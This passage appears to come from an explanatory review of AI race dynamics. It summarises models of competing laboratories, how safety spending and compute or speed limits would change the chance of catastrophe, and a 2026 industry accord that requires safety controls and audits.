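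Lower risk can also weaken cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms and finds that they cannot sustain an agreement to slow down when the risk is low enough. A safety method could therefore remove the fear that sustained an agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that even the threat of a larger catastrophe would not slow a race, because it would hurt every competitor equally. The two results differ largely over whether a firm can expect to make itself safer by slowing down.

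Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that progress in capability can also have the opposite effect, leading a reasonable developer to spend more on safety. Once its model is useful enough, a little more usefulness is worth less to the developer than a little more safety. This is most likely when the developer isn't afraid of losing to a rival.

Gan's model illustrates how much safety work can reduce risk while a race continues. In its imagined scenario, three laboratories race from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists. This takes them 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, that chance would fall to 54%. A common rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would extend the 18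 months to 69 and lower the chance to 4%.

The extra safety spending achieves relatively little partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Five times as much computing power for safety makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, whereas a slower pace gives researchers years more to learn. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. If the danger continued beyond that point, the benefit of a slower approach could be smaller.

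The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, though the audits may still reduce risk. A government could instead cap the risk each laboratory may take, but a laboratory at the cap could use every improvement in safety to go faster. Under a limit on speed, the same improvement would lower risk, as in the first row of the table, but the limit could hold back a laboratory that had found a safe way to go faster.
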